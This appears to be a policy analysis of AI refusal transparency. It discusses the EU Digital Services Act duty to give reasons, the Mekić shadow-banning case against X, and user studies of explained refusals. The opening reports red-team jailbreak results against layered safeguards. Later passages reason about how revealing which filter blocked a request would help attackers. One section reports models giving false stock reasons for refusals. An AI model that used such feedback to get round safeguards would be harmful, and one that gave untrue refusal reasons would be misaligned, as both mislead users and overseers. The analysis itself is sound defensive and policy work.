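All the available circumvention tests are of safeguards that act openly. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers attack a version in which the second monitor blocked dangerous prompts and answers. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six test requests. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It used a single message and succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 tries per request. These results support Anthropic's point that attackers can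 probe a visible safeguard, but the testers had no silent version for comparison.

After internal and external testing of Fable 5, however, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's visible cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A visible safeguard can therefore be hard to beat, at least if the company accepts that it will also catch a lot of legitimate security work.

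A before-and-after comparison for the frontier AI filter would have little value because the hidden version was in use for about two days and the interruption on 12 June followed almost at once. Anthropic could learn more from a controlled test in which two groups of hired testers, one with notices and one without, try to get help with the same forbidden tasks. Reviewers would also count the harmless requests that each version catches. Both groups would know about the experiment, so no customer would have to receive a secretly weakened answer.

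## The duty to give reasons under the EU Digital Services Act

When a social network in the European Union removes a post or shows it to fewer people, it generally has to tell the author and explain why. This duty comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on services that handle users' content. The duty leaves companies much less room for secrecy than OpenAI and Anthropic had when they rerouted or weakened answers without a notice. The explanation has to name the rule the author broke, which usually reveals the policy category, but it doesn't have to name the filter that caught the post. However, it is doubtful whether the duty applies when a chatbot refuses a private request.

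### Who has to explain what

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at those users' request. Social networks, web hosts and cloud storage all count, whatever their size. The legal text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" for any of four restrictions:

- limiting the visibility of a specific item, by removing it, blocking access to it or demoting it
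- stopping or limiting payments, such as a video maker's share of advertising revenue
- suspending or ending the service, in whole or in part
- suspending or closing the user's account

The duty applies only if the provider acts because it considers the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms. A general change to a ranking system, such as showing all violent videos to fewer people, probably requires only a public description, but a provider that restricts specific items has to write to the people affected.

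The statement must identify the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries. It must give the facts the provider relied on, including whether the provider acted on a complaint or on its own initiative. If software helped to detect the content or make the decision, the statement must say so. The provider must also name the law or contract term, explain why the content broke it and tell the user how to appeal.

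The statement of reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances and enable the user to appeal effectively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act describes the statement as a tool for understanding and possibly challenging a provider's decision. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, must also offer an internal complaints procedure, unless they are small companies. They may not use software alone to decide those complaints.

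Providers don't owe a statement of reasons if they have no electronic contact details for the user, or if they are carrying out an order from a public authority that follows the Act's own procedure. The Act also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertising spread through bots or fake accounts. Lawmakers didn't explain why, but an explanation would help spammers adjust their next batch, and the provider would have to send it to thousands of fake accounts. For spam, at least, the law therefore allows the kind of silence McKenzie and colleagues recommend for AI safeguards.

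The exemption covers only commercial content, so war propaganda spread by the same bots would normally fall outside it. If an attacker sends an AI service a quarter of a million disguised questions about weapons, the questions are deceptive and high-volume but don't advertise anything. If Article 17 covered those questions, this exemption wouldn't free the provider from explaining each refusal.

### A hidden restriction in an Amsterdam court

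Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, had a paid account on X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The article contained the term "child porn", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and X's automated system flagged the post.

X then restricted Mekić's whole account without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when others began to type it. Mekić found out from other users and wrote to X. X replied that a specialist would review his request and might get back to him "in select cases".

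He sued through a European small-claims procedure, which doesn't require a lawyer. In January 2024, X's representative finally identified the post and acknowledged that it hadn't broken any rule. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July that X had breached Article 17.

X argued that it had restricted an account and not a specific item, so the rule on visibility didn't apply. The court rejected this because reducing the visibility of a whole account also reduces the visibility of every post on it. X also claimed that it had explained the restriction in three messages. The court found that the first contained none of the required information. X couldn't prove that Mekić had received the second, which described X's automated checks only in general terms. The third came three months after the restriction and left out how far the restriction had gone and how he could appeal.

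Finally, X argued that it handles too many posts to send such messages. The court replied that X would have to substantiate this, and that the Act requires more of large platforms than of smaller ones.

Despite this finding, the court refused to issue a formal declaration that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić now knew the reason and hadn't claimed any harm from the missing statement. It also saw no point in ordering X to tell him about his appeal options when he was already in court. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, called the ruling the first, to his knowledge, on shadow banning under Article 17, and also the first award of damages under the DSA. But the court awarded the damages, $1.87, for breach of contract, because Mekić had paid for a service he didn't fully receive. X also had to give him a proper contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

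At the hearing, X complained that the small-claims procedure allows no appeal. Case details in a parliamentary question by Kathmann and Dassen (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, show that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2026 ruling against X was in a separate case about access to personal data.

The restriction in the judgment resembles Anthropic's original hidden safeguard in Fable 5 more than a uniform refusal, because Mekić could keep posting and had no sign that anything was wrong. A message reading "we have restricted your account" would at least have let him know he had something to complain about, though it would still have fallen well short of what Article 17 requires.

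### A removed post and a refused request

Suppose someone posts a guide to purifying a restricted chemical on a discussion forum, and the forum removes it. The following statement would probably satisfy Article 17:

> On 12 May 2026 we permanently removed your post "Purifying solvents at home", so nobody in the EU can see it any more. The post gave temperatures and quantities for purifying a chemical that only licensed buyers may own. We found it during our own checks, not through a complaint. Software detected the post, and a moderator decided to remove it. Section 4.2 of our terms forbids instructions for making or purifying restricted chemicals. Your post broke this rule because a reader could have followed it step by step. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, using the link below. You can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body or to court.

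If the same person asked a chatbot for the instructions, a typical refusal might be "I can't help with purifying that chemical, but I can explain how purification works in general." A filter's stock message would probably contain even less information. The table compares the two and shows what each element would reveal if an AI company had to include it in a refusal.

| Required element | In the forum's statement | In the chatbot's refusal | Reveals the policy category? | Reveals the layer? |
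|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, territory, duration | Permanent removal in the EU | Only that no help is coming | No | Not if the wording is simply "we did not answer" |
| Facts relied on | Temperatures and quantities in the post | The subject of the request | Usually | Only if they separate the request from the answer |
| Use of automation | Software detected, a person decided | Missing | No | Not if the wording is simply "automated" |
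| Legal or contractual ground | Section 4.2 of the terms | Missing | Yes | No |
| Routes of appeal | Complaint, settlement body, court | Missing | No | No |

### Giving a reason without naming a layer

An input filter, a safety-trained model and an output filter are all automated, so a company could truthfully write "an automated system made this decision" after a block by any of them, without revealing to an attacker which one acted. The Amsterdam court criticised X for leaving out the restriction, the facts, the legal basis and the routes of appeal, but it didn't ask which program had flagged the post.

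The required facts are more likely to reveal which layer blocked the request. If a company wrote "your message asked for quantities", the user would suspect the input filter or the model. If it wrote "the answer would have contained quantities", the user would know that the model had complied and that the output filter had blocked the answer. The company could instead describe only the subject, as in "this exchange concerned the purification of a restricted chemical".

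A user might object that this isn't precise enough for an appeal. For example, a student might ask a harmless question about solvents, and the output filter might block the answer because the model added a dangerous detail that nobody requested. The student can't defend their question properly without knowing that the problem lay in the answer. A court might agree, since the Amsterdam court was dissatisfied with X's general description of its checks. The company could reply that the law requires only what is "reasonably possible" and that more detail would help attackers. After the X judgment, the company would be unwise to rely on that claim without evidence, and the STACK experiment doesn't isolate how much attackers gain from knowing which layer blocked a request.

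A good statement of reasons can reveal a great deal to an attacker even if the layer stays hidden. The forum's message shows that the temperatures and quantities caused the removal, so the author could try again without them or put them in code. Someone attacking an AI filter might find such a hint more useful than the filter's name.

The duty under Article 17 also applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, so a provider couldn't delay the statement by a week to slow down an attack.

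### Does a chatbot host anything?

The duty to give reasons applies to AI refusals only if the service is a hosting service and the refusal counts as a restriction. Legal scholars disagree about whether generative AI services are hosting services. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition, because users request text from a model but hardly provide any. They relied on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a service can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting what its users offer. A company whose model writes the text is less neutral than one that promotes its users' offers.

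Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for the model's answers. But they point out that users write the prompts, and that ChatGPT stores them so that people can reopen and continue old conversations. In their view, anyone who uses such a service implicitly asks it to store what they type. They add that the Act requires a "direct request" only for spreading information to the public, not for storing it.

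Their argument is plausible for saved conversations, but it may prove too much. A translation website that keeps a history would also be hosting its users' sentences, although most people would call it a translation service. The argument is weaker still for temporary chats, which people choose because they don't want a lasting record. (OpenAI keeps those chats for 30 days anyway.)

Even if ChatGPT does host prompts, a refusal doesn't fit easily into the list of restrictions. The prompt usually stays in the user's history, so nobody has removed or demoted it. Calling one unanswered message a partial suspension of the service seems a stretch. OpenAI reads the phrase quite broadly in its statistics, where it files warnings to users under "Provision of the service Suspension", according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Using that reporting category doesn't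 mean OpenAI admits that it owes reasons for every refusal.

The answer could also depend on which layer blocked the request. An input filter reacts to what the user wrote, which is the kind of ground Article 17 covers. An output filter reacts to the model's text, which the user didn't provide. A model refusal is harder to classify because the model responds to a particular prompt, but its developer trained it to refuse general categories of prompts, much as a social network might change its ranking system for a whole class of videos.

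Following these distinctions closely would create a new leak. If a company sent statements of reasons only after input-filter blocks, because the law required them only there, an attacker who received one would know that the input filter had blocked the request. The company could avoid this by sending the same kind of statement after every refusal, even when the law did not require one.

### Shared chats, custom GPTs and closed accounts

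The duty is easier to apply to material that users store or share on purpose. The table shows how Article 17 would probably apply to different situations on a service like ChatGPT, of which only the first is fairly clear.

| What happens | Does Article 17 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider removes a public custom GPT | Almost certainly | A user created and uploaded it |
| The provider disables a link to a shared chat | Probably | The user asked the service to keep the chat available |
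| The provider closes an account because of its prompts | Probably, if storing prompts counts as hosting | Article 17 lists account closures |
| An input filter blocks a private prompt | Doubtful | The user's text is at issue, but it becomes no less visible |
| An output filter stops an answer | Probably not | The model wrote the text |

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which a paying user has added instructions and documents. Its creator can let any registered user find it, so Lorente and Gardhouse treat this part of ChatGPT as an online platform. Under that classification, a creator whose GPT is removed should get a statement of reasons and access to an internal complaints procedure.

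Anyone with the link can open a shared chat, but other users can't search for it within ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore don't count link sharing as spreading information to the public. Their view affects the complaints procedure, which only platforms must offer, but not Article 17, which covers all hosting services. Although the model wrote part of the chat, the user arguably provides all of it by choosing to publish it, just as they would by pasting the model's answer into a forum post.

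OpenAI already handles part of ChatGPT under these rules. Its report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, its developer forum and the first version of Sora, a video generator, but doesn't list the API for developers. Users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaints procedure. For ChatGPT itself, an earlier OpenAI report covered account closures over illegal or forbidden content and the moderation of particular features, which suggests that it didn't count ordinary refusals.

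A duty to explain could harm security most when a provider closes an account. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT 200 disguised questions about malware and loses the account because 15 of them looked suspicious. Article 17 would require the provider to give the facts behind its decision. If the statement listed the 15 questions, the attacker would learn that the other 185 disguises had probably gone unnoticed. A statement that mentioned only "repeated requests for malicious code" would be much safer, but an honest security researcher who received it might not know which project to defend in an appeal.

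The company could give the exact questions only to people who appeal, after a staff member has reviewed the case. The law requires a statement that makes an appeal possible, so the first message would still need enough detail for an innocent user to recognise what went wrong. The amount of detail needed will vary from case to case.

### What the Commission has decided about ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts "including by searching the web", as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Before the designation, a Commission spokesman had said only that language models might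 fall under the Act and that this needed "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported.

The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, fundamental rights and elections. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, doesn't address whether a refused prompt requires a statement of reasons.

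Classifying a service as a search engine also doesn't establish whether it is a host. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service and divides such services into three types: those that merely transmit information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosts. But it doesn't assign search engines to any of these types. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they must be hosts, partly because search engines keep their users' queries to personalise results. Other scholars have found that search engines don't fit neatly into any of the types.

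If search engines are hosts, a website that a search engine removes from its results has the clearest claim to an explanation. A publisher might receive a statement of reasons if ChatGPT Search stopped showing its pages because they broke OpenAI's rules, but a person whose question ChatGPT refused might not. The words "any affected recipients" are broad enough to include readers, but lawmakers seem to have had authors in mind.

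It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI publishes EU user numbers only for the search function, which had 159.1 million users. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe this as part of ChatGPT's user base. They write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think may include the chat function.

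Lorente and Gardhouse go further and would count every ChatGPT user. They would treat the chatbot as a search engine even when it answers from its training data alone, because it meets the same need for information. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* takes a narrower approach to the company's own products, listing about 22.2 million monthly EU users for its search engine and, separately, 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai.

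The designation may help outsiders study refusals even if individual users never get a right to reasons. Once the additional duties apply in January 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its countermeasures work, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. If refusals fell within such a study, researchers could request data on how often each layer blocks harmless questions about health or elections. OpenAI could then tell vetted researchers which layer blocked a request while still giving users uniform refusals. The researchers would still have to show that their request concerned a systemic risk and that the data came from a part of ChatGPT that the designation covers.

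### Chatbots inside social networks

Many people use AI through a service that is clearly a host. If X hides a user's post containing an image made by its chatbot Grok, the user should get a statement of reasons, since it doesn't matter who made the image in a post. If Grok declines to make the image, the same doubts arise as for ChatGPT, even though X is a platform.

Public prompts complicate this. On X, for example, people can ask Grok a question in an ordinary post. If a filter only stops Grok from replying, the post remains visible and X has probably not restricted it. If the filter also keeps the post out of search results, X has done much the same as it did to Mekić. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta has begun to make some users' conversations with its chatbot public, which could make more prompts count as published content.

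Courts can also require an AI feature to block more without addressing explanations. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court banned the use of Grok to create sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to generate illegal content, and the penalties can reach €10 million. Whether X has to give reasons when Grok refuses to make such images is a separate question under Article 17.

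### Asking for the company's internal records

People may learn more about individual AI refusals through the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, than through the DSA's Article 17. The GDPR lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. For some fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, the company must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. A single refusal would rarely be significant enough, but losing an account that someone needs for work might be.

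Mekić also used this right against X, in the case that reached the Court of Appeal. X gave him only about a tenth of his data and cited company secrets, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) adds that X tried to withhold large parts of its internal moderation notes. The court ordered full access, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply.

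If an AI company keeps an internal record, linked to a customer's account, of which safeguard layer blocked a request, the customer could argue that the record is personal data and ask for a copy. The company might object that releasing it would expose its security measures. The ruling against X suggests that the company would need a better argument than calling the information secret.

Access requests probably pose a modest risk to uniform refusals, because companies normally have a month to answer them. As with the delayed reports discussed earlier, the wait would hinder an attacker who improves one prompt step by step far more than one who tests a batch of ready-made tricks. The company could reduce the risk by deleting the detailed records after a few weeks, but its support staff could not then explain older refusals to honest customers.

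## Studies of how people respond to explained and unexplained refusals

The EU's duty to give reasons assumes that people can use an explanation. Researchers have studied whether they can, on Reddit and, more recently, with chatbots. Participants generally preferred refusals that gave a reason, and liked a partial answer even more. Nobody seems to have tested whether knowing which safeguard layer acted helps people.

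### Who receives refusals

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 950 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of refusals go to legitimate users. The share is this high, despite the filter's low error rate, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 9,999 to 1.

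This depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are. If 1 request in 100 were malicious instead of 1 in 10,000, only about a third of refusals would go to legitimate users.

A single persistent attacker can also change the ratio. The table adds one attacker's attempts to the original example. It assumes the filter keeps catching 95% of them, although a good attacker would improve with practice. The last row uses roughly the number of queries in one automated run against the input filter in STACK.

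| Attacker's extra attempts | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of refusals that reach legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 49,995 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 5,700 | 49,995 | 90% |
| 50,000 | 48,450 | 49,995 | 51% |
| 250,000 | 238,450 | 49,995 | 17% |

The number of people hardly changes because each row adds only one person. If the provider explained every refusal, most of the explanations in the last row would go to that attacker. If it explained only the first 20 refusals on each account, about 98% of explanations would again go to legitimate users, unless the attacker spread the attempts over thousands of accounts.

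### How the assumed error rate compares with published ones

The assumed 0.5% is close to the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for Anthropic's first pair of filters. They used 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude's app, so the increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points from sampling error alone.

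They counted all additional refusals, including justified ones. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their newer system's refusal rate on real traffic from its first week in service. The refusal rate approximates the false-positive rate well as long as attacks are rare. In the example without the extra attacker, the filter blocks 0.51% of all requests and 0.50% of legitimate ones. The attacker's 250,000 extra attempts would raise the refusal rate to 2.8% without adding any false positives.

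Some published rates, such as 7.41% for Yu and colleagues' filter and 15% for the filters in STACK, are much higher because researchers used difficult material or strict settings. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, isn't comparable either because it includes justified blocks.

Even if the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of legitimate requests, a tenth of the assumed rate, about 5,000 of its 5,950 refusals (84%) would still be mistakes.

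### Explained removals on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. When moderators remove a post, they sometimes tell the poster why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to study whether these explanations change what people do next.

The researchers first sorted the explanations by subject with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. Many explanations taught users the community's rules. They then used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. Users who had received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

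The size of the effect came up in a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, also called *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Kutsuwamushi, a commenter who moderates two large Reddit communities, said that explaining every removal would reduce future removals by 20%, but that this wouldn't reduce moderators' workload. The figure is rough because it is a commenter's paraphrase, and its meaning depends on whether it refers to removals or to odds. If moderators would otherwise remove 30% of someone's later posts, a 20% drop in removals would bring that down to 24%, but a 20% drop in the odds would bring it down only to about 26%.

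The study can't establish that explanations caused the difference, because moderators chose which removals to explain. Another commenter in the thread asked whether moderators had simply become good at stepping in when they sensed it would go well. Kutsuwamushi had described doing something similar, explaining fewer removals to save time and avoid abusive replies.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose moderators remove posts by 50 newcomers who misread the rules and 50 troublemakers. Whether or not they get an explanation, 20% of the newcomers and 60% of the troublemakers will have another post removed. The moderators explain the removal to 40 newcomers and 10 troublemakers. Later, 28% of the people who got an explanation have another post removed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The explanations had no effect. The rate is nearly half as high among people who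 got one only because most of them were newcomers.

Regression can correct for differences that researchers can measure, such as how often someone posted before, but not for a moderator's hunch. People who leave after an unexplained removal also complicate the comparison, because they have no later posts to remove. Someone whose post is removed has usually just broken a rule, and either the removal or the rule-breaking may explain a change in their later behavior. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examines this problem in a Reddit debating community. To settle whether explanations make a difference, moderators would have to choose at random which removals to explain.

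A newer study has similar findings to Jhaver's and the same weakness. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that University of Florida researchers followed about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and write better posts, and the association was stronger when moderators had explained the removal.

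Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Of these, 37% didn't understand why, and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. However, this may be partly because people who already think a removal is fair remember the explanation better.

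### What Reddit can tell us about AI refusals

Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community* quotes Jhaver asking whether it is fair to expect volunteers to write explanations. An AI service can attach them automatically. The Reddit comparison between bots and humans is encouraging for AI companies because it suggests that automatic explanations needn't be worse than handwritten ones.

A short label may not be enough, though. The study was discussed on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, in a thread titled *Transparency in moderation really matters*. One user complained that people only learn that others flagged their post. Another replied that the message also gives the type of flag, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". The first user still thought "inappropriate" was too vague for someone who considered their post fine. A policy category like "cyber" could likewise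 be too vague for an honest programmer whose request was blocked.

The main outcome of the Reddit study is harder to apply to AI safeguards. On Reddit, fewer later removals usually mean that people have learned the rules, and other users can see what they post. On an AI service, fewer later blocks could also mean that attackers have learned to disguise forbidden requests. A provider that saw fewer blocks after explaining its refusals would have to check the requests that got through to know why.

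### Five ways to answer a suspicious question

Chatbot experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who sees which refusal. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, a paper by Wester, Schrills and colleagues for the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared several styles of refusal. According to Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, brief refusals with no reason frustrated participants the most and seemed less useful, appropriate and relevant to them than more informative ones. Participants responded better to refusals that offered information or pointed to something else.

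*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built on that work in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots and rated two answers from each, for 3,840 ratings in total. The questions looked harmless, but participants were given a motive to imagine for asking them. For example, they might ask how to make fire without matches because they were going camping or wanted to destroy evidence of a crime.

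GPT-4o had written five answers to every question in advance:

- A **direct refusal** only declined.
- An **explanation-based refusal** declined and gave a reason.
- A **redirection** declined and offered related information.
- **Partial compliance** gave general information without usable details, and didn't mention that anything was missing.
- **Full compliance** answered the question.

The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression, on scales from 1 to 7. A high score for frustration is bad.

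| Answer | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Compared with a direct refusal, explaining the refusal raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only about 0.8. That makes sense, since an explanation doesn't give someone who needs to know how to light a fire that information. Partial compliance raised satisfaction by about 2 points because it gave people some of what they wanted.

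Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly stated its reason, although Zheng and colleagues describe partial compliance as deliberately vague and it creates an illusion of compliance. The ratings measured only how open the answer seemed, because participants had no way to check what it left out. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 might have scored well on such a questionnaire until users learned about it. A chatbot could also comply partially without hiding it, by giving the general information and saying that it has left out the details, but this experiment didn't test that.

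The imagined motive had almost no effect on participants' satisfaction, which depended mostly on whether the answer matched what they expected. The researchers couldn't verify that people stayed in their roles, and someone who only pretends to need an answer loses nothing when it doesn't come. Each exchange was a single question and answer, so participants couldn't reword their question or find out whether an explanation helped. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health conversations as part of a longer exchange, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

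### When refusals become frequent

Nahar and colleagues tested whether explanations still help after several refusals. In February 2026, they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with answers prepared in advance. Some answers were true and some contained hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. One group got no refusals, while the others got two or four. They based the higher number on a test in which an Alibaba model, Qwen2-VL, refused 23.4% of harmless prompts.

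The AI refused by saying "I'm unable to answer that question", and half of the groups that got refusals also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When the AI refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

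So explanations may be least helpful to the people filters block most often. A biologist who gets the same polite reason ten times a day will probably stop finding it reassuring. But the reasons in this experiment were short, and participants couldn't act on them. An explanation that showed the biologist how to avoid the next block might keep helping for longer.

Participants were also more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations less accurate than true answers. The group that got no refusals was slightly more satisfied than the group that got two explained refusals (3.38 against 3.21), although half the answers it received were false. A provider that chose its safeguards by user satisfaction alone would therefore hardly ever refuse.

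These refusals concerned missing knowledge, not safety. "I couldn't find enough information" doesn't suggest that the user did anything wrong, whereas a safety refusal can feel like an accusation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reason would help more or less in a safety refusal. It might help more by showing that the system reacted to the subject and not to the person, or less if the person finds the reason insulting.

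### Reasons that are false or don't help

An explanation for a refusal can please users without being true. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) analysed the reasons models gave for declining to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues. GPT-4.1 often claimed that a text was too long or complex. Models also cited legal concerns, although the researchers doubted that repeating Wikipedia would create much liability for a company. The researchers treat such explanations as learned refusal language that may not reflect the actual cause.

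*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals into those that give no reason, those that mainly claim the model lacks an ability or access to something, and those that mainly cite the company's rules. Users respond differently to the last two. Someone who believes that a text is too long will cut it into pieces, which won't help if the subject caused the refusal. The reason given also doesn't reliably show which safeguard layer refused the request, since a filter's stock message and a model's own refusal can both cite a rule.

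A true explanation can also fail to tell someone everything they need to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of decisions by access-control systems, which determine who may open a file or use a service. Another language model scores each explanation on whether its reasons are true, whether changing only the facts it names would make the request succeed, and how good it is overall for the person making the request. If an employee can't open a file because they lack a permit and are on the wrong network, "You lack a permit" is true, but getting the permit alone won't let them open the file.

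The same can happen with AI safeguards. If the input filter blocks a request that the model would also have refused, a user who is told about the filter may reword the request and then have the model refuse it. To give complete advice, the service would have to report every layer that would have blocked the request, which would help an attacker even more than reporting only the first.

### Has anyone tested layer attribution?

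None of these studies compares people who know which safeguard blocked a request with people who don't. The chatbot experiments vary the reason, the amount of help or the number of refusals. Participants saw answers prepared in advance, so no filter blocked anything during the experiments.

The closest comparison is *Who, Why, and How*, a 2026 study of almost 11.8 million Reddit moderation events between 2021 and 2025. It compares what users did after a bot, an individual moderator or a moderator team acted. But users may react differently to human moderators because they can argue with them. All the layers of an AI service are automatic, so whether an input filter or an output filter blocked a request will probably matter much less to most people.

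A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could give people an ordinary task on a working chatbot, wrongly block some of their requests, and tell only half of the participants which layer blocked them. They would count how many people finish the task and how many attempts they need. Satisfaction ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because participants might like an explanation that doesn't help them. If naming the layer had half the effect of adding a reason, researchers would need about four times as many participants to detect it equally reliably.

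### Who would benefit from knowing the layer

An occasional chatbot user would probably benefit a little from knowing which safeguard blocked a request. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a painkiller is safe, and the output filter blocks the answer because the model has added a lethal dose. If the nurse learns that the answer caused the block, they can ask for only the safe dose. If the input filter had blocked the question, rewording it would make more sense, and if the model had refused, explaining why they need the information might help.

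Without knowing which layer blocked the request, the nurse would have to try the three remedies in turn. If each is equally likely to work, that takes two attempts on average instead of one. In the earlier model with three strong layers, the same information saves an attacker almost a million attempts. The service could give the nurse most of the benefit without revealing the layer by showing a general suggestion after every refusal, such as "try asking for less detail or explaining what you need".

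People who regularly work on sensitive subjects have more to gain from knowing the source of each block, because they could learn over time which layer blocks them most often. But verification or a quick appeal would probably help them more.

Developers have the strongest case for being given an explanation, because one faulty instruction in an application can cause thousands of blocked requests, and a developer who finds and fixes it prevents the same refusal for all the application's users.
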